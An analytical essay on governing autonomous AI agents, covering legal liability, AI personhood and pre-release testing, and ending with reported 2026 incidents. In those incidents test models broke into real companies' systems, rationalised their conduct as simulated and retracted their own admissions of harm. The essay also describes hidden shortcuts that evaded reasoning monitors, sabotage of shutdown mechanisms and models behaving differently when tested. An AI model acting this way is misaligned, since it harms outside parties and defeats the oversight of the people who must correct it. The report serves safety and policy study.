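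### Harm before release

A rule about release would not have prevented the most serious incidents of 2026, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other companies got out during testing, before any approval for release would have been due. The EU's powers may not cover such tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption applies.

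The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is clearly in the real world. The lawyers can reply that this limit applies only to planned trials, and that these developers meant to keep their agents in a test environment. On that reading, a developer is exempt because it lost control of its test, which seems perverse. A court might well read the Act differently.

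A better reply is that testing a system is also a way of using it. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses even before there is a vaccine to sell. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), a coalition asks for mandatory independent evaluation and more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them internally. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do some of this work.

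Evaluators still have to run a model to find out what it does, so some risk is unavoidable. They can keep it small by starting on computers with no internet connection and adding access in stages. Jarmak similarly recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time for each type of action. Testing in stages is slower, and an isolated test cannot reveal everything an agent would do with real systems to explore. But the companies that the developer's agents hacked had no say in its decision to run the test.

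### Models that cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model, but it cannot delete the copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would face a similar problem, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machine. Depending on how the final text treats these models, the bill might effectively ban publishing the most powerful ones.

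This objection weakens the case for rules that rely on recall, but it makes approval before release more important. Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it fully controls whether anyone else can run the model, and afterwards it has almost no control. Approval should therefore require stronger evidence for a model with published weights than for one that the developer runs on its own servers and can switch off. Some people will remove the published model's safeguards or train it further, so the evidence should also cover what the model can do after those changes.

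Requiring approval in one country does not stop a developer in another from publishing a model, and it does not affect models that are already public. For these, the remaining option is what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call social control, restricting the circumstances in which people use a machine. A regulator can forbid a travel firm to connect an unapproved agent to hotels' systems, whatever model the agent runs on. It would have much more trouble finding someone like MJ Rathbun's owner. Regulators can therefore keep uncontrolled systems out of businesses that have something to lose, but not out of use entirely.

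### How much control is enough

No system is perfectly controlled. A rule against using anything that might act in an unwanted way would also rule out cars, elevators and human clerks. This is why Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make acceptable risk the threshold. They don't give a figure, and the right one depends on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the people at risk accepted that risk, and how useful the system is. A one-in-500,000 chance per task of wrecking a hotel's records might be acceptable if hotels keep backups and the travel firm pays for the damage. The same chance of shutting down a hospital would be far too high.

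Showing that an agent meets even a modest threshold takes a lot of testing. If an agent fails at a rate of *p* per booking, the chance that it completes *n* independent bookings without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, a tester needs a failure-free run of about 3 divided by that limit, because an agent failing at exactly the limit would have only about a 5% chance of completing such a run. For a limit of 1 in 500,000, that is 1.5 million bookings, or 15 years of business for a firm that handles 100,000 a year. One failure during testing would raise the total to about 2.4 million.

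The travel firm could test with simulated bookings at little expense, but a simulation includes only the problems that somebody thought to put in it, and nobody might have thought of the forgotten password. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. For catastrophic harms, the acceptable rate is so low that nobody could run enough trials to confirm that a system meets it.

Evidence about the limits placed on an agent is often easier to get than evidence about the agent itself. An engineer can check that the travel firm's connection to the hotel allows new bookings but not deletions, without having to predict what the agent will try. The firm can also pay people to try to get around this limit, and run drills to time how long it takes to stop the agent. Li and colleagues want developers to report such measurements alongside the usual figures on harmful answers.

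Barriers have flaws too, and a capable agent may find one that nobody knew about, as happened to the careful travel firm. The evidence that a barrier works therefore has to include attacks by agents at least as capable as the one behind it. That evidence is no longer valid once a developer replaces the model, because a barrier that held against the old model may not hold against the new one.

### Who has to prove it

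A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while most products can go on sale unless someone shows that they are dangerous. The MONITOR Act would treat advanced models more like medicines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks themselves, but the Commission must find a reason to keep a model off the market.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the firms. They choose to run the system, they profit from it, and they have the test results and the logs. The hotel has neither and may not know that an agent is about to log in. If the hotel had to prove that the agent was uncontrollable, it could do so only after the deletion, which is too late on this view.

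The main danger is that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and bans also harm people. If a regulator demands near-certainty, patients in Matthias's clinic, which has no pathologist, may die of cancers that an imperfect machine would have found. The burden should therefore be heaviest where a failure would be severe, hard to reverse and suffered by people who gain nothing from the system. It can be much lighter where not using the system would be worse and the people at risk have accepted the risk.

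The burden should also be divided according to what each company controls. The developer can show how often its model breaks rules and whether its shutdown mechanism works. The travel firm can show what its agent can reach, and it has to test the combined system because the developer never sees it. Someone independent should then check the evidence from both. Private verifiers will have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them. Government evaluators avoid that problem but need to understand the models as well as the companies do. A travel firm that cannot yet produce this evidence can still let its agent search for hotels and have a clerk make the bookings.

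## The view that the AI system should answer for itself

A regulator can order a travel firm to switch off its agent, but it has nobody to order if no one is running the agent any more. Suppose a man sets up an agent that sells hotel rooms on commission and pays for its own servers out of its earnings. He dies, his family knows nothing about the agent, and it keeps running. If it deletes a hotel's records, the hotel may have nobody to sue.

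Some lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the law should sometimes proceed against the agent itself, because it made the decision, may still be running when the people behind it are dead or in hiding, and may control money that could go to the victim. They can hold this view without thinking that the agent is conscious or can feel guilty.

### Personhood as a bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a status that societies confer to solve practical problems, and rejects the search for an inner property that makes something a person. It describes personhood as a bundle of the obligations a person owes everyone else (responsibilities) and the obligations everyone else owes that person (rights). The bundle needs a stable name or address so that others can find whoever holds it.

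Societies can assign the rights and duties of legal personhood separately, as they do with property rights when a tenant farmer can work a field that only the landlord can sell. An AI agent could make contracts, and lose money for breaking them, without having a vote or a right to anyone's care. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 largely so that people would have duties toward it.

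A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would fail because a known owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did, and because some owners will die or hide behind shell companies. The first problem is a poor reason to give agents personhood, because a legislature can impose strict liability, which makes the owner's argument irrelevant. The second is more serious, since no liability rule helps a victim who cannot locate the liable owner.

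Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give a reason for holding AI agents liable that applies even when their owners are known. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, it may make sense to hold Walmart liable, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who could have prevented the killings simply by not committing them. They think agents are similar, because even a careful owner cannot predict everything an agent will do, and checking every step would cost more than the agent is worth. The comparison holds only if agents respond to the threat of a penalty, which critics doubt.

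### Ships and companies

Maritime law already lets people sue a ship itself. Someone harmed by a ship can ask a court to arrest it, and if the owners do not appear and pay, the court can sell it. The rule exists because ships can do enormous damage and their owners are often far away and hard to sue. Leibo and colleagues point out that nobody adopted it because they thought ships were conscious.

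One American case comes close to the argument from control. In *The China* (1868), a steamship collided with a brig near New York through the fault of a pilot whom state law had required the ship to take on. The Supreme Court held the ship liable anyway, so its owners could lose it over the mistake of a man they had not freely chosen.

A company can also own property, make contracts and be sued, and it stays the same company when everyone in it is replaced. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run.

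But a ship is valuable and hard to replace, so selling it raises money for the victim. A copy of an agent's software may be worth nothing to the hotel, and someone else can make another copy in minutes. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, so they have reason to keep it out of trouble. Anyone who wants an agent to answer for itself has to find substitutes for the ship's resale value and for the shareholders and managers who have something to lose.

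### What answering would require

Arbel and colleagues would start with a public registry that records each A-corp's human owners and the limits of its authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per contract. The A-corp would digitally sign each action, and a bank or hotel could check the signature in milliseconds. Its managing agent could give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to read settings but not change them. Arbel and colleagues expect that registration will eventually need to be mandatory, because some agents would lie about their identity and some businesses would prefer not to ask about it.

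The registered identity would then have to last. People cannot easily change their bodies, but an agent that has lost its registration could copy itself and apply again, much as dishonest traders close an indebted company and open a new one. Leibo and colleagues discuss two defenses. One gives each agent a permanent identifier and a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct. The other lets an agent trade only if supervisors or an organization vouch for it and share the penalty when it misbehaves.

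It can also be unclear where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty if each cares only about herself, but a court has to punish both if they are content so long as either gets what she wants. Copies of a model could resemble either pair. The A-corp is meant to avoid this problem, because whichever agents run it will lose resources when it has to pay. A-corps that give power to agents with conflicting goals should also eventually go broke, though this is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet.

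The agent then needs something to pay with. Roman slave owners could give a slave a fund for doing business, the *peculium*, which also capped the owner's liability. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, such as an escrow account or insurance. If nobody else is liable, a small fund gives whoever profits from the agent little reason to pay for a safer one. In the earlier example, an accident costs a hotel $100,000 and happens once in 500,000 bookings. If the agent has $5,000, the hotel recovers a twentieth of its loss, and the expected cost to whoever profits from the agent drops from 20 cents a booking to one cent.

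Finally, there has to be a sanction. A court could freeze the agent's account, cut off its computing power or revoke its registration. These measures would stop a faulty agent whether or not it cared about them, but they would deter it only if the prospect of them changed what it did beforehand.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament raised the idea in a resolution of February 16, 2017. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, the resolution said that the autonomy of robots raised the question of whether they needed a new legal category. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including that the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

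The resolution was not binding. In 2018 more than 150 experts, many of them in robotics and law, objected to electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, and that companies were a bad model because a company always has people directing it. The following year an expert group appointed by the Commission found electronic persons unnecessary, since existing people and companies could answer for the harm. It added that an electronic person would need funds of its own, which would in effect cap what victims could recover. By October 2020 the Parliament also considered legal personality for AI unnecessary.

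The expert group's argument is convincing for a robot with a known maker and owner, but less so for the dead man's agent. Scholars still disagree about whether such cases justify personhood. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) finds that neither the practical nor the moral grounds are sufficient yet. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) supports a limited form of personhood as a precaution, given the possible harms and the uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious.

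### Deterrence without blame

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, would hold the AI system accountable without blaming it. A "hard AI crime" is an intentional act by an AI agent that would be a crime if a person did it, and for which no human is criminally responsible. Their main example is a trading agent whose only instruction is to make money. It discovers that it can move prices by placing large orders and canceling them before they go through. It intends the manipulation as a means to profit, in the same thin sense that the booking agent intended the deletion as a means to get a room.

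They think it makes no sense to blame an agent that cannot respond to moral reasons. But if it chooses whatever has the highest expected value, it will treat a penalty as a cost. In their example honest trading is worth 2 units. Manipulation is worth 10 if it goes undetected and 8 if it is detected, and the chance of detection is 20%. Its expected value is therefore

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

and the agent cheats. A penalty of 100 on detection lowers this to −10.4, so the agent trades honestly. Any penalty above 38 would do. If the authorities caught only one manipulation in 50, however, it would have to exceed 398.

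Their agent values only its user's interests, so the penalty deters it because the user could lose money. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that users may pay regardless of fault, and would require deployers to build in a mechanism that makes the agent take account of penalties or obey the law outright. A later project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law concludes that the only people fit for punishment are those who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the humans who set up the agent.

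Nerantzi and Sartor also say that agents of this kind are still rare. The booking agent runs on a language model that has no explicit table of costs and benefits, and announcing a fine may not change what it does. The developer would have to train it to respond to fines, and might do better to train it not to delete other people's records. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that the law sometimes lets people break a rule and pay, as when a firm breaks a contract and compensates the other side, and that an agent which weighs costs can handle such cases. That is a fair point about contracts, but no one wants agents to delete a season's reservations whenever the benefit exceeds the fine.

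### Does the sanction reach the agent?

The critics mainly object that the consequences fall on somebody else. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist and an agent that each loosen an error check so that a failing simulation will finish. The scientist knows beforehand that this could damage their career. The agent has no career, and may have nothing to lose even if it predicts a penalty accurately. When someone discovers the problem, engineers adjust the software, which DeBardeleben considers engineering feedback rather than a way of holding the agent to account.

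The AI system also can't give much of an account in Bovens's sense. It can write an explanation, but Reed and colleagues warned that the explanation may have nothing to do with why the system acted. The signed records in a registry would be more reliable evidence of what happened, but a court would still need a person to answer for the decisions behind them.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that a court could punish the right target. If the court punishes one instance of a model, the user can open a new chat and do the same thing again. If it punishes the whole model, it also punishes every instance that did nothing wrong.

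Arbel and colleagues can answer part of this. An A-corp's money is in one place however many instances it uses, and an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a competent one should try not to lose them, even if it feels nothing. DeBardeleben grants that a future system might care about its own continuation, but warns that it might then hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. There is some evidence for this worry. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. These are old models, and a fine is a milder threat than deletion, but it seems unwise to try to make agents safer by giving them more to protect.

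Personhood might also make it harder to switch agents off. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to frontier AI would be disastrous and that natural persons should stay in control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) replies that American law would allow even an AI system with fundamental rights to be suspended for safety in almost every relevant case, as long as its weights and state are kept. An agent with duties but no right to exist would be even easier to suspend. Hoel and Aguirre's warning about a slippery slope still applies, though, because people who grow attached to such agents may press for them to have more rights.

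### Would the owners escape?

Adam Schiavi, a neurointensive care doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, thinks personhood would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people say the agent did it, not them. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), he proposes that every agent have a publicly named "human-of-record". This person would set limits on what the agent may do, have the right to stop it, and stay answerable even if it went beyond those limits.

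Companies already distance themselves from their AI systems, even though the systems are not recognized as persons. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, recall that after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name.

The best reply to Schiavi is that legal personhood for an AI system can add a liable party without releasing anyone else. When an employee injures somebody at work, for example, the victim can often sue both the employee and the employer. Personhood could even increase owners' liability, because it would remove the UK taskforce's objection that vicarious liability cannot apply when an AI system is not a legal person.

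Laundering is a bigger danger if personhood comes with limited liability. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability as the default for A-corps, partly because it would encourage people to register them. Owners would generally risk only what they had put in, although courts could still hold some of them liable, such as when they had left the A-corp with too little money. Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop the limit if it works badly. Starting without it would be safer, because owners used to the limit will fight to keep it.

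### The booking agent, with and without an owner

Suppose first that the law makes the travel firm's agent a person with a deposit of $20,000 and holds it to the standard of a competent clerk. The agent falls short, so the hotel collects the $20,000 even if the firm was careful. If the firm is also liable for its agent's wrongs, it owes the other $80,000. If its liability stops at the deposit, the hotel bears that loss, although it knows which firm was making money from the agent. A rule that made the firm directly liable would be much simpler and would give the hotel the full amount. The deposit would help if the firm went bankrupt, but so would compulsory insurance. The hotel also learns more by questioning the manager about the password than by questioning the agent. There is therefore little reason to make an agent a person when its owner is known.

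In the case of the dead man's agent, the hotel should first seek payment from his estate. Software cannot own money under present law, so whatever is in the agent's account probably belongs to the estate, and the hotel may have a claim on it. If nobody can work out who he was, a procedure like the arrest of a ship would be useful. A court could freeze the account, pay the hotel from whatever it held, and order the hosting company to suspend the agent. If the man had registered the agent and paid a deposit, the hotel would get at least that much. But a man who never told his family about the agent may not have registered it either, and someone like MJ Rathbun's owner, who wanted to stay anonymous, would have good reason not to.

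That leaves the businesses that keep the agent running, such as the hosting company, the payment service and perhaps the developer whose model it uses. Leibo and colleagues propose that model providers check agents' credentials and refuse service to those under sanction. These businesses did not choose the agent's task, but once the hotel tells them what happened, they know about the danger and can cut the agent off. If they keep taking its money, they should answer for what it does next. An agent that runs an open model on hardware nobody can locate may still be out of reach, and a hotel that wins a judgment against it will probably collect nothing.

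## How far developers can steer their models

No single line of code makes a model use stray passwords, so a developer that learns its model does this can only try to make the behavior rarer. How well this works matters to all five views. If developers can make harmful behavior as rare as they like, premise 2 of the argument from control is false for most accidents. If they can't, the case is stronger for making them pay no matter how careful they were, or for keeping their models out of use.

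### What a developer can adjust

A language model first learns to continue text. The developer chooses the text and can leave some of it out, but there is too much for anyone to read, so nobody knows in advance everything the model will learn.

The developer then gives the model tasks and rewards good results, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers call a task and its scoring rule an "environment". Each reward adjusts the model's weights to make whatever it just did more likely. If the model cheats and the scoring software doesn't detect it, training makes cheating more likely too.

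According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April 2026 it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as rewarded cheating and broken tasks. Two months earlier it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one.

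Developers also write down principles for their models. In the constitution for its Claude models, for example, Anthropic asks them to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. The document affects their behavior only as far as training makes them follow it.

Tests before release don't change the model, but they can give the developer a reason to retrain it, delay it or cancel it.

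Safeguards work from outside the model by blocking or flagging its inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A developer can therefore change what customers get from a model without retraining it.

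### Why training only changes the odds

A model writes its output piece by piece. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually chooses among the pieces partly at random. Training changes these probabilities but seldom reduces one to zero, so the same model in the same situation may delete a hotel's records on one run and ask a clerk for help on the next. The probabilities also depend on everything the model has read during the task, much of which the developer never saw.

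An accident like the hotel's needs a situation that invites the harmful act (a trap, for short) and a model that goes ahead:

Pr(harm) = Pr(trap) × Pr(harm | trap)

Training mostly affects the last term, which is how often the model goes ahead when it meets a trap. How often traps arise depends more on deployers and on chance. Suppose that booking agents running on one model handle 10 million bookings a year, and that one booking in 100,000 combines an error message with a stray password, making 100 traps a year. If the model goes ahead in 80% of them, 80 hotels lose their records. If the developer cuts that rate to 30%, 50 fewer hotels lose their records each year, but the developer can't predict which 30 still will.

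The developer then has a lot of control over how many accidents happen, but hardly any over whether one involves a particular hotel. Control over the number is enough for blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, but not under Matthias's stricter view.

### Four incidents and seven runs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

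That search missed some runs. In August, while assembling records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the findings on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

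All four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular, an outside partner, had built. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the safeguards that come with the released models were off. There were seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

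- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It got into the company's systems and downloaded user data. In the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's database.
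- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It ended up in a third party's system, where it read one person's private information.

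### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents it knew of "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated, and the company largely accepted this. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it recognized a real target.

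By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and described two faults in the models as well as the configuration mistake. One was biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the targets were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

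Mythos 5's own account was unreliable. Researchers paused its run at various points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note. When it admitted possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it usually took the admission back. It stopped or did less in only 7% of these cases.

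The July result also became less reassuring. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run many times from the point where it had stopped, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in 5.5% of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

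The operational explanation was incomplete but correct. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. People had full control over how the environments were sealed, whatever the models were inclined to do.

### What made the models stop

To find out what would have changed the outcome, Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there.

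When Mythos 5 was shown stronger signs that the internet was real, just as it was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the new evidence. It gave up that route every time only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

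Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. When the researchers showed the same material to separate copies of the model one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the material came from real systems about 1% of the time.

A reminder not to touch anything outside the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs a new instruction.

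Opus 4.7 already regarded the company as real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. When they added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate dropped to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. A direct note from the operator stopped the behavior completely. A developer that had studied only Mythos 5 might have concentrated on teaching models to recognize real systems, which would have done little to change Opus 4.7's behavior.

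The internal research model mostly needed permission to stop. When the researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

These replays start in the middle of a run, where earlier misconduct may encourage more. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises from scratch that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. It counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

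An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. In its July review, Anthropic had found harmful break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs presumably contained no trap. The simulated exercises estimate how often a model goes ahead once it is in a trap, and Anthropic admits it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice.

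### The search for a cause

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2% to 3% of training episodes. But they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding them consistently.

In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the websites were simulated, which they were. Because much of a model's training takes place in simulations, it may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

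Anthropic found one decision it regrets. It had built a few training environments to teach models to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company usually saw between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and the company released it.

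Anthropic now calls leaving those environments out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed Mythos 5's training from a point halfway through, using a broader set of these environments. It then scored both versions for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The comparison is fairly well controlled because both versions started from the same point, though Anthropic had fewer of these environments when it made its original choice.

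Anthropic also tried to make a model worse by training it on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. Flawed environments can therefore make a model's behavior much worse, even if they don't fully explain the real incidents.

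This makes it hard to say how much blame Anthropic deserves for Mythos 5. If it reasonably believed that the two versions were about equally safe, it did little wrong in choosing the more usable one. The answer therefore depends on whether its tests should have been better.

Anthropic's tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. None had covered a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had been surprised before. In an April risk update, it called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, while acknowledging that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most concerning behavior emerged only after a 24-hour review, once employees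 were using it under monitoring. A developer may release a model with a fault it could have corrected because it doesn't know the fault is there.

### A penalty that hid the behavior

Training can also make a fault harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well it went.

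Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic also tries not to, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally trained on reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

Developers need a model's reasoning to be honest partly because their monitors read it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning led the monitor, also a Claude model, to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Claude also did the detailed review in the scan of 481 million transcripts, so its results should be treated with some caution, although the scan found all four known incidents.

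Safeguards that block actions did better. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public models would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. Another filter, which checks an agent's actions for unintended harm, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Filters can stop a particular act, which training cannot guarantee, but they work only when switched on. They were off in these tests because the purpose was to measure what the models could do without them.

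Monitoring may also get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models before release for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Improvement from one model to the next

The best evidence that steering works is how much a developer can improve its models once it knows about a problem. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model. The new model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026)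 also reported a lower tendency to escape.

Anthropic's September tests had provided earlier evidence that developers can steer their models. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a simulated boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that can make such a big improvement in a few months probably has at least some control over its models.

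But the improvement is uneven. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the simulated security exercises. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of the same exercises. The drop from 82% to about 30% therefore owes much to how unusually badly Mythos 5 behaved.

Opus 5 shows the same unevenness in the replays. It declined to go ahead every time when given Mythos 5's transcript just before the harmful step, but nearly always went ahead when given the internal research model's transcript. Developers work on the failures they have seen, and a good result on one of those doesn't show how the model will handle a new kind of trap.

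Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company raised it because the incidents had left it more uncertain, not because the new models had done worse.

### Models that notice the test

A low rate of misbehavior in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and models increasingly suspect it when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

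A model can suspect a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic also looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had affected a real choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by the blogger cheema (2026), who complains that the company says almost nothing about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

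Awareness of being tested could make Anthropic's figures too high or too low, and nobody knows which. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, the true rate of sandbox violations is higher than 3.1%. But the incidents suggest that awareness can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 excused its conduct by reasoning that nothing around it was real. In the simulated security exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

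The same uncertainty applies to the incident AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5 in July. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They are right, because a model that does harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation will do real harm when that belief is mistaken. Good behavior in a test the model has recognized deserves much less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

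More realistic tests would help. In earlier work on three Claude models, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace where the models could not reliably distinguish ordinary tasks from real use, but could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. For example, a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to give it an opportunity to do so, and real work rarely offers such a clear one.

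Outside checks have also been limited. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for the four incidents.

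### How much control developers have

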